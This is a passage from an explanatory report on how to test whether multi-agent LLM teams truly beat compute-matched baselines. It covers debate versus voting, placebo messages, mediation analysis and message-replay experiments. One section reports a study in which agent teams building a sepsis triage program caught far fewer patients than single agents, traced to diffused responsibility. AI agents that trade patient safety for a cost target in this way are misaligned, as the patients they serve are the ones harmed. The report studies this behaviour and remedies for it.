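A third round raises the number to 35. If agents reread the entire discussion each time, including their own messages, three rounds use as many tokens as 52.5 samples. The formula counts every token equally, but providers often charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, so matching by price could give a different number.

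### A gain that became a deficit

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether debate improves on simple voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged their results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run had an accuracy of 0.670, a vote over five samples 0.747, and a two-round debate among five agents 0.715. The debate's lead over the single run splits into two parts:

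debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

0.045 = 0.076 − 0.031

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) On average, sampling alone added more than the whole apparent gain, and the debate then lost some of what sampling had added. The vote also took less computation than the debate, since it used the answers the five agents gave before reading each other's messages.

Debate was ahead of the vote in six combinations, tied in one and behind in seven. The six leads count as undetermined because the vote used fewer tokens than debate. About half of the average deficit comes from one case, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% on arithmetic by voting and 76% by debating. Without that case, the average deficit is 0.016.

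Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after a round of debate equals its value before. Messages change individual agents' beliefs, but the changes towards and away from the correct answer cancel out on average.

A team can lose accuracy even when its average member doesn't. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion then leads them all to adopt the answer of one randomly chosen member, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority vote drops to 60% because all five votes are now the same.

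### Answers that change during a discussion

Discussion can still raise average accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Let c be the probability that a wrong answer becomes right in a round, s the probability that a right answer becomes wrong, and p the share of agents that are right. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × s

The change is zero when p = c / (c + s). Discussion raises accuracy when p is below this threshold and lowers it when p is above. With c = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. Agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55% after one round and 58.5% after two. Agents that start at 80% fall to 76% and then to about 73%. A wrong answer is twice as likely to change as a right one, but at 80% accuracy there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

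An outside check can move the threshold. If unit tests blocked four out of five harmful changes and no useful ones, s would fall to 0.02 and the threshold would rise to 0.91. The baseline would then need the same tests, or the comparison would measure the value of the tests instead of the discussion.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, however many partners agree with an agent. Measured rates are also easy to misread, because answers can change without any communication. Suppose agents have a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. They get 60 right, then answer all 100 again without exchanging messages. About 24 of the 40 wrong answers become right, and about 24 of the 60 right answers become wrong. The 24 newly right answers could be mistaken for corrections prompted by messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends subtracting the rates from a control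 in which agents answer again without communicating. The same control would help anyone who counts changed answers as evidence that agents acted on each other's messages.

### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the published tables of nine studies, covering 516 configurations of agent teams. Five of the studies reported both a single run and a sampled baseline, which gave 318 paired comparisons. Teams beat the single run in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 (43%) they did not beat the sampled baseline. By one estimate, only 15 of those 53 leads over the single run had exceeded the margin of error.

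Across 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, including Kim and colleagues' runs with matched iteration limits, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. They were ahead in 26%. Applied to all 516 configurations, the rule about who used more gives these verdicts:

| Verdict | Configurations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline that used no more did at least as well | 356 | 69% |
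| The team beat a baseline with an equal limit or a higher cost | 51 | 10% |
| Undetermined | 109 | 21% |

These shares don't measure how often agent teams fail in general, because six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, one study supplied 180 of the configurations, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a systematic search. One study reported only the best baseline score from several runs, which biases the comparison against teams. Under the statistical model, a new study could still find a positive average. The audit gives stronger support to the claim that the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion than to the claim that teams seldom help.

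Developers also use computation when they try different team designs. In a simulation where no design was truly better than the baseline, picking the best of 20 led to a false claim of a gain 24.6% of the time. Testing the selected design on separate questions reduced the rate of false claims to 2.0%.

### Debates with placebo messages

Comparing a discussion with a compute-matched vote shows whether the discussion was worth the computation it used, but not whether the content of the messages mattered. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with placebo messages. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debated for three rounds. The placebo version replaced each message an agent received with an answer to a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's character count. The first test used 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and every agent saw the whole question.

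| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with placebo messages | 55.0% | 19,144 |

Debate seems to add almost 16 points over a single run, but agents that read irrelevant messages gained 14 points. Unfinished answers may explain part of the difference between debate and a single run, since the program could not read an answer in 16% of the single runs, compared with 4% of the calls in the debates. Debate scored 1.5 points below the vote, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above, so a small benefit over the vote remains possible.

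The second test, Hidden Profile, gave communication more opportunity to help. Agents had to choose the best of four candidates using ten criteria. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. The other six favoured the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of them. On the criteria each agent saw, the decoy led by 6 points, but over all ten the right candidate won 38 points to 32. The table shows the results for 200 such problems.

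| System | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote over the five partial views | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers from partial views | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate between agents with partial views | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with placebo messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | none |

The planned analysis compared debate with a curve fitted to the votes over one to five partial views. Debate was 7.3 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 12.2. But the voting pool used only a sixth of the debate's tokens, so this lead can't establish a gain under the rule. With a stricter curve, the lead fell to 3.5 points and its interval included zero. The 30-answer vote, added later, used within 2.5% of the debate's token count and scored 17.2 points lower than debate (12.0 to 22.8).

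Even that large lead is poor evidence that the agents pooled their facts. Each partial view points to the decoy, so adding votes only makes the wrong choice more certain. Any method that leads agents to pick the decoy less often will beat the vote, even choosing at random. The debate did worse than both random choice and the placebo, and the agents disclosed all their private criteria in only 12 of the 200 problems.

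The placebo debate scored 6.5 points higher than the real one, but this doesn't show that real messages did harm. The interval ran from about 15 points in the placebo's favour to 1 point in the real debate's, and the placebo agents used 48% more tokens. Since the same four names appear in every problem, a message about another problem could recommend any of them. In exploratory logs, an agent whose four partners all named the decoy abandoned it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time in the placebo. The placebo probably scattered the answers, which would explain why its accuracy was close to chance.

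Placebo messages can also distract agents and lower accuracy, which would make real messages look useful by comparison. A claim that the content helped therefore requires the team to beat both the placebo version and a compute-matched baseline without messages. On MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.7 points above the placebo but did not beat the vote.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a single agent the whole team's allowance of thinking tokens instead of using the extra computation for voting. The paper tests four models with five team designs on two sets of multi-step questions, MuSiQue and FRAMES. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, agents solve them in turn, and another agent combines the results. The table shows average accuracy over the models and both question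 sets.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Teams lead only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too low for either system to produce a useful chain of reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent has the highest average, but it leads debate by less than a point at the highest limits.

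Systems could use fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed, and they used different amounts. On MuSiQue with a 10,000-token limit, a single DeepSeek-R1-70B agent used 724 thinking tokens on average and scored 41.7%, while debate used 2,506 and scored only 36.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the standard single agent on MuSiQue at every limit. At 5,000 tokens it scored 47.0% against 41.9%, but its reported thinking-token count was about three times as high. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, it scored 45.5% with about half of debate's tokens. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from getting the model to think more.

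The token counts for Gemini are doubtful. In one case, the provider's interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens when the visible reasoning came to roughly 359. Tran and Kiela could control only the limit they requested, so Gemini's actual token use may have differed even when the requested budgets were equal.

They also give a mathematical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Processing information can't add to what it reveals about Y, so:

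I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the information that one thing gives about another. An ideal solo agent therefore never does worse than a team, since it could work through the same steps itself.

This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, and real models often don't. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the assumption fails by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. With 30% of the tokens masked, the single agent scored 23.4% and the sequential team 22.1%. With 70% masked, the single agent scored 22.0% and the team 23.1%. Replacing 70% of the tokens with random ones also put the team ahead, but deleting 70% of them or adding distracting sentences did not. The reversal was small, and it required far more damage than most users' prompts would contain.

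### Where teams can still win

The information argument doesn't apply when no agent can have all of C. A document collection may be too large for one model's context, or the facts may belong to organisations that won't share them. Messages can then give an agent information it lacks, which a vote among uninformed agents can't do. The right baseline depends on the practical alternative. If one agent could be given all the evidence, as in Hidden Profile, the baseline is that agent's 92.5%. If privacy rules forbid that, the fair comparison is with agents that have the same partial views and don't communicate. If the documents are too long for one context, the baseline might be a single agent that reads them in pieces and keeps notes.

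Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's exploratory programming test somewhat supports this argument. Three agents each knew one of three requirements for a Python function, and unit tests checked every final program. Across 80 tasks, the share of working programs was 8.7 percentage points higher with real messages than with placebo messages, while the amount of computation was similar. The interval for this difference runs from −1.3 to 18.8 points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

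Teams may also do better when the evidence is not divided among their members. In one of the nine audited studies, Wunderlich and colleagues gave a larger Llama model 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A vote over ten samples scored 68.7%, a debate 70.0%, and a system in which a model combines several drafts 71.4%. The computation was roughly comparable but not matched question by question, so the audit counts both leads over the vote as undetermined. On another benchmark, a team workflow designed by people scored 96.5%, and a five-sample vote scored 57.0%. The workflow had specialised tools that the vote lacked, and nobody tested a single agent with those tools.

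Mixing different models could also produce a gain, because they may make different mistakes. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined answers from Llama and Qwen, the two models' errors overlapped less than those of two samples from the same model, but the mixed vote was only 0.3 points more accurate. A debate between different models should still be compared with a vote among those same models, or the benefit of variety will be mistaken for a benefit of discussion.

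### What a compute-matched gain leaves open

Beating a well-matched baseline shows that communicating helped a team, but not that its agents misunderstand each other less than before. In the school trip example, the planner could start copying the transport agent's finished answer instead of doing its own calculation. The team would get more trips right, and no vote among agents with partial facts could match it, even if the planner still ignored every message about the number of staff.

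Misalignment can also fall without producing a compute-matched gain. If agents begin to confirm each fact before using it, they may misread each other less often but use so many tokens that a simple vote given the same token budget matches their accuracy.

When comparing two versions of a team, researchers should give the old version as much computation as the new one uses. The prompts that recovered part of the collaboration tax, for instance, also made agents write more, so a fair control would have pairs with the original prompts write just as much, perhaps by checking their own work. If the new prompts still did better, the extra text would no longer explain the gain, but the prompts might have improved each agent's private reasoning instead of its understanding of what its partner knew.

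## Tracing a gain to reduced misalignment

A developer who credits a gain to better cooperation is claiming that a change to the system made misalignment less common, and that this reduction made the team more accurate. In this claim, misalignment is a mediator, a variable through which a change affects an outcome. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence, because either can be true without the other. For example, a rule that agents must confirm facts may prevent misreadings that the last agent would have corrected anyway, or it may raise accuracy only because it makes every agent check its arithmetic.

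### How much of a gain misalignment can explain

Suppose a new version of a team raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, while the share of misaligned runs falls from 40% to 30%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with misalignment | 40% | 30% |
| Accuracy in aligned runs | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy in misaligned runs | 37.5% | 46.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 70% |

If accuracy in aligned and misaligned runs had stayed at its old levels, the new version would have scored 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.375 = 63.75%. Reduced misalignment would then explain 3.75 of the 10 points. The other 6.25 points come from higher accuracy within each kind of run, perhaps because the individual agents improved. If the calculation uses the new version's accuracies instead, reduced misalignment explains 0.1 × (80 − 46.7) = 3.3 points, so developers should report which accuracies they used.

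Even the 3.75-point figure assumes that misalignment causes the whole difference between 75% and 37.5%. Hard tasks could produce the same difference by causing both misalignment and failure. In the following example, misalignment does no harm.

| | Easy tasks (half) | Hard tasks (half) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with misalignment | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Accuracy in aligned runs | 90% | 30% | 75% |
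| Accuracy in misaligned runs | 90% | 30% | 37.5% |

The last column is identical to the old version of the team. Yet on tasks of the same difficulty, misaligned runs succeed just as often as aligned ones, so removing all misalignment would not raise the success rate. The simple comparison can also understate the harm from misalignment if agents communicate carelessly mainly on easy tasks.

Running each task many times and comparing aligned with misaligned runs of the same task removes the effect of difficulty, but not the effect of other differences between runs. For example, an agent that happens to start from a wrong assumption may misread its partner and also get the answer wrong for reasons unrelated to the misreading.

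Assigning runs at random to the old or new version doesn't solve this problem either. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* lists four conditions for splitting an effect into a part that passes through a mediator and a part that doesn't. In terms of agent teams, they are:

- Nothing unmeasured influences both which version runs and how much misalignment occurs.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both which version runs and accuracy.
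- Nothing unmeasured influences both misalignment and accuracy.
- The change itself doesn't affect anything that influences both misalignment and accuracy.

Random assignment should guarantee the first two conditions, but not the others. According to *Causal mediation and sensitivity analysis for mixed-scale data*, the claim that researchers have measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome is unfalsifiable. The last condition fails easily in agent teams. For example, a prompt that asks agents to confirm facts also makes them write more, and the extra reasoning may reduce both misreadings and calculation errors.

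### Three more working programs in ChatDev

MAST includes a case study that reports accuracy and failure labels before and after a change. Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role prompts so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, because the chief product officer had been ending discussions with the chief executive too early. On 32 programming tasks, success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. Success reached 40.6% in a separate redesign, where work continued until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all reviews or the agents reached a maximum number of rounds.

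The new prompts raised the number of working programs from 8 to 11, a gain of 9.4 points. Even if no task got worse, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). The redesign added five working programs, which is closer to significance (p = 0.06 on the same assumption), but it also allowed more rounds of work. Detecting a true rise from 25% to 34.4% with 80% probability would take about 370 runs of each version. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that ChatDev already solved 89.6% of the time, the new prompts added 0.7 points.

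Cemri and colleagues also used the same prompts to set the rule about who has the final say and to tell the agents that check the program to concentrate on edge cases specific to the task. Better checking could produce three more working programs even if the conversations between the chief officers stayed the same.

The failure labels don't resolve this. The model annotator found fewer failures across failure modes after both changes. If the rule about the final say had been responsible, disobeyed roles and premature termination should have fallen most, while an unrelated mode such as step repetition should have changed little. The annotator would also have reported a general decline if it checked working programs less thoroughly for faults. Moreover, MAST classifies disobeyed roles as a system design issue, so fewer of them wouldn't count as less inter-agent misalignment.

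A second case study, on AG2, has better statistics but the same difficulty. Cemri and colleagues ran 200 mathematics problems six times with each set-up. With GPT-4o, a restructured prompt raised accuracy from 84.25% to 89.00%, and a redesign with three specialised agents reached 88.83% (p = 0.03 for each). With GPT-4, the prompt helped by a similar amount, but the redesign had no significant effect (p = 0.4). The new prompt instructed the solver to verify its work step by step and, unlike the old one, specified what to answer when a problem lacks necessary data. Both instructions could help a solver working alone, so the gain from the prompt may not come from reduced misalignment.

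The case studies are therefore reasonable evidence that changing a system's prompts and structure can improve it without a better model, which is the main point Cemri and colleagues use them to support. They don't show that reduced misalignment caused the improvement.

### A safety gap traced to diffused responsibility

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, measured a proposed mediator in every run. It compared single agents with teams on tasks where a safety goal and a business goal conflict. In the main task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that caught 27 of the 28 test cases and treated nobody else would have cost $1,445 per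 patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

The standard team had a project manager and eight coders, who each received one module and couldn't message each other. On Claude Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 points lower on safety than single agents. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6. The gaps were smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

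Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent treats a problem with the whole system as someone else's job. This fits the definition of inter-agent misalignment because the agents interpret their own tasks in ways that leave part of the common task uncovered. A language model read every transcript and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, observed harmful results and tried to fix them. Although each team had nine agents who could have done this, teams using Mythos Preview tested the program less often than a single agent did.

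The researchers then used regressions to estimate the difference in safety score between each set-up and the standard team, before and after accounting for the three behaviours. If the behaviours explain a difference, it should shrink. The table shows the results for the five models together, in percentage points.

| Compared with the standard team | Sepsis: difference | Sepsis: after accounting for behaviours | Share explained | Recommender: difference | Recommender: after accounting for behaviours | Share explained |
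|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% | 12.4 | 10.4 | 16% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 13% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% | 1.5 | −0.2 | too small to divide |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1% |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 23% |

On the sepsis task, the three behaviours account for 20 points (95% interval 11 to 30) of the 24-point gap between teams and single agents. On the recommender task, they account for 2 of 12 points, and none of the explained parts is statistically significant. Agents in standard teams rarely noticed harm on that task (in 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task), so most of its gap must have another source.

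The 84% is not a causal share because, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, they assigned the set-ups at random but only observed the behaviours. General caution could make agents both test more and treat more patients, and treating more patients directly raises the safety score. The annotator also received each run's final results before reading the transcripts, which may have biased its labels even though it had to support each recorded behaviour with a quotation.

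The remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. In one set-up, a single coder was the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file. In another, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Both prompts emphasised safety, but only the single lead nearly closed the sepsis gap on most models. This fits diffusion of responsibility, and extra mentions of safety don't easily explain it. Reviews by other agents, including those focused on safety, didn't reliably help.

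Even so, the lead probably does more than restore responsibility. On Sonnet 4.6, adding a lead raised the teams' score by 16 points, even though single agents had scored less than a point above teams. Because there was almost no gap to close, the lead may simply have made teams more cautious. The safety document seems to work the same way, since it raised the sepsis score by 15 points without getting agents to test more or notice more harm.

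Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy. Similar measures also helped in a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals, where teams running on Opus 4.1 produced less ethical work than single agents. All five models in the study come from Anthropic, so teams running on other companies' models may respond differently.

### Changing a message and replaying the run

These studies still need to set the level of the mediator by experiment. This is rarely possible in research on people, because a person's score on the mediator is a response to the treatment. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* mentions an exception, double randomisation, in which researchers assign both the treatment and the mediator. Such experiments are much easier with agent teams, because an experimenter can save a run just before an agent reads a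 message, then delete, replace or correct the message and replay the rest several times.

In the school trip example, suppose the experimenter changes the number of staff, which the planner ignored, from 12 to 20 in everything the planner receives. The group then has 140 people and needs four buses. A planner that uses the number of staff submits 4, while one that ignores it still submits 3. A planner that copies the transport agent's total would also submit 4, so the test shows that the information affected the answer, but not that the planner understood it.

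Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, explain why looking at the messages alone isn't enough. They distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages relate to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiving agent's behaviour. They trained pairs of small neural networks to play games where each agent could send a symbol before acting. The symbols predicted the sender's next action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans, but changing the symbol almost never changed what the partner did.

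In another experiment, Lowe and colleagues replaced every symbol with a random one before the partner saw it. The senders' original symbols still predicted the senders' actions just as well, although no partner could have learned anything from them. This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its symbol and its action. The relationship almost disappeared when agents used separate networks for the two choices.

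To measure listening, they proposed the causal influence of communication. The experimenter holds the situation fixed, changes the message and calculates how much the message reveals about the receiver's action:

influence = sum over all messages and actions of p(message) × p(action given message) × log₂[p(action given message) / p(action)]

Suppose the planner's messages mention 12 or 20 staff with equal probability. If it always submits 3 buses, the influence is 0. If it always submits the number that matches the message, the influence is 1 bit. If it does so 90% of the time, the influence is 0.53 bits.

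Lowe and colleagues also warn against simply removing messages. Neural networks are sensitive to unusual inputs, so a blank where a message should be may cause a failure even if the message contained nothing useful. A placebo message is a better comparison.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that exchange internal representations instead of text. On 100 school mathematics problems, messages lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 1.0 point, a small net change that combined two opposing effects. Messages about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, so the presence of a message did harm. Accuracy was 5.2 points higher with messages about the right problem than with those, so the content helped, though slightly less than the presence of a message hurt. A message that the receiver generated for itself worked about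 as well as the partner's, so there was no clear benefit from having a second agent.

A message can also make its receiver's answer worse. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent evidence, such as relevant passages or a database's structure, and either hid another agent's draft answer, showed it, or showed it with its conclusion reversed. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, the draft overturned 11.1% of the answers that the agent got right without it, and 32% in the worst case. In 77 of the 82 overturned answers that the researchers examined, the agent had copied the specific wrong answer in the draft.

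Giving the agent a second attempt without a draft had far less effect. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers when it saw the draft and 2 when it didn't. In all 11 combinations tested, reversing a correct conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it. Hiding drafts helped when they were wrong but lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points when they were right. A change that stops agents from ignoring each other could therefore lower accuracy if the senders are often wrong, and one that makes agents more sceptical could raise it.

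These opposite effects can cancel out in the final score. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixed each agent's initial answer to a medical question, then varied what the agent received from a partner before it could revise. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

| What the agent receives | Wrong answers corrected when the partner was right | Right answers kept when the partner was wrong | Estimated overall accuracy |
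|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it may revise | 6.9% | 98.3% | 70.3% |
| The partner's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% | not estimated |
| The partner's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% | 70.9% |

Full reasoning helped agents correct far more mistakes but also led them to give up far more correct answers. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, partly because these two effects offset each other and partly because the agents usually agreed to begin with.

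Developers can use the same method on longer runs that have failed. In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes which step caused a failure and rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or instruction at that step. The system then replays the run from there three times. Replaying the run tests the proposed cause, whereas Wang and colleagues' method relies on a model to judge what a correction would have done.

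Ma and colleagues count an explanation as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carry out the new instruction in at least two replays and still make little or no progress. In one case, the model's explanation was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. Of 234 explanations from three sets of web and research tasks, 21% were validated, 20% refuted and 7% partly validated. The other 53% were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. One agent, for example, had no way to jump to the bottom of a page.

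A successful replay is weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems. A failed run may succeed when rerun without any edit, as happened in nearly half of the group bookings that Paliskara and colleagues reran. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two ways of revising the final answer, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed cases, but that comparison doesn't show how often an unedited replay from the same step would succeed. The new instruction may also contain a better plan, which would help even if the agents had understood each other perfectly.

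Replays also measure a message's effect within one particular history. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), which compares real, hidden and neutral messages from the same saved point, limits its conclusions to the histories and tasks it tested. A permanent change to a team also alters what the agents do before the saved point, so the developer still has to run the new version from the beginning.

### A test plan for a claimed gain

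Suppose a developer adds a read-back rule, which requires an agent to repeat a fact from another agent and wait for confirmation before using it. The same update also improves the prompt of the agent that checks the final answer. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and misalignment falls from 40% to 30%, as in the example at the start of this section. The following tests could show that reduced misalignment did not cause the gain.

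1. Fix the metric in advance. The developer could define a misaligned run as one in which an agent acts on a wrong value for a fact that its partner holds and has sent. The test tasks should be ones that played no part in designing the rule. If this rate doesn't fall, the claim fails, even if some other measure of misalignment improves.

2. Assign runs to the two versions at random, with every task in both groups, and give the old version as much computation as the new one uses. With perfect labels, about 350 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting either the rise in accuracy or the fall in misalignment. If accuracy is no higher than that of the old version with equal computation, the rule has produced no gain to explain.

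3. Label the runs without knowing the version or the outcome. This takes some care, because the read-back messages reveal which version produced a trace. Labellers can instead compare the values that agents acted on with the values their partners sent, without seeing the confirmations. If the fall in misalignment disappears under these conditions, the original labels probably reflected what the labellers expected.

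4. Try the rule on solo tasks as a negative control, a test in which the supposed mechanism can't operate. A single agent receives all the facts and must repeat each one and check it against its source. If its accuracy also rises by 10 points, the rule improves individual work and cooperation need not have improved at all. If it rises by 6 points, about 4 remain for cooperation to explain, assuming that the individual benefit is equally large in a team.

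5. Remove the components one at a time. With only two components, the developer can run all four combinations, which also shows whether they depend on each other. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, the lead and the document together raised the sepsis score by 10 points less than the sum of their separate effects, but raised the recommender score by about 2 points more. If the gain survives without the read-back rule, or misalignment falls with the rule alone but accuracy doesn't rise, the claim fails.

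6. Put the misalignment back. In a random half of the new version's runs, a program changes a fact after the read-back, so that the receiving agent acts on a wrong value. The errors should be ones that occurred in the old version, or the damage may be worse than natural misalignment. In the other half, the program rewords the message without changing its meaning. If the figures in the example reflect true effects, damaging every run in the first half would lower accuracy from 70% to 46.7%, a difference that about 70 runs in each half would probably detect. Since 70% of those runs would otherwise have been aligned, each newly misaligned run costs 23.3 / 0.7 = 33 points. Multiplying this by the 10-point fall in misalignment gives 3.3 points of the original gain. If the damaged runs do just as well as the reworded ones, misalignment of this kind doesn't affect accuracy and can't explain any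 of the gain.

7. Repair the old version. A program corrects wrong values before the agents act on them, without adding the read-back rule or the new checking prompt. If the repairs bring misalignment down to 30% but accuracy stays at 60%, something else in the update produced the gain. The program should correct only the facts and not suggest what to do with them, because advice could help an agent that had understood its partner.

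8. Replace some of the agents with partners that the developer didn't use when designing the rule, preferably ones running on a different model. Copies of one model may share habits, such as always giving the row before the column, that make a weak rule look effective. The developer should test the old and new versions with the same new partners, since a stronger partner would raise accuracy under either. If misalignment no longer falls with new partners, the rule worked only for the original pairing. If misalignment falls but accuracy doesn't rise, the claim fails for the new teams, perhaps because their agents were already repairing the errors that the rule prevents.
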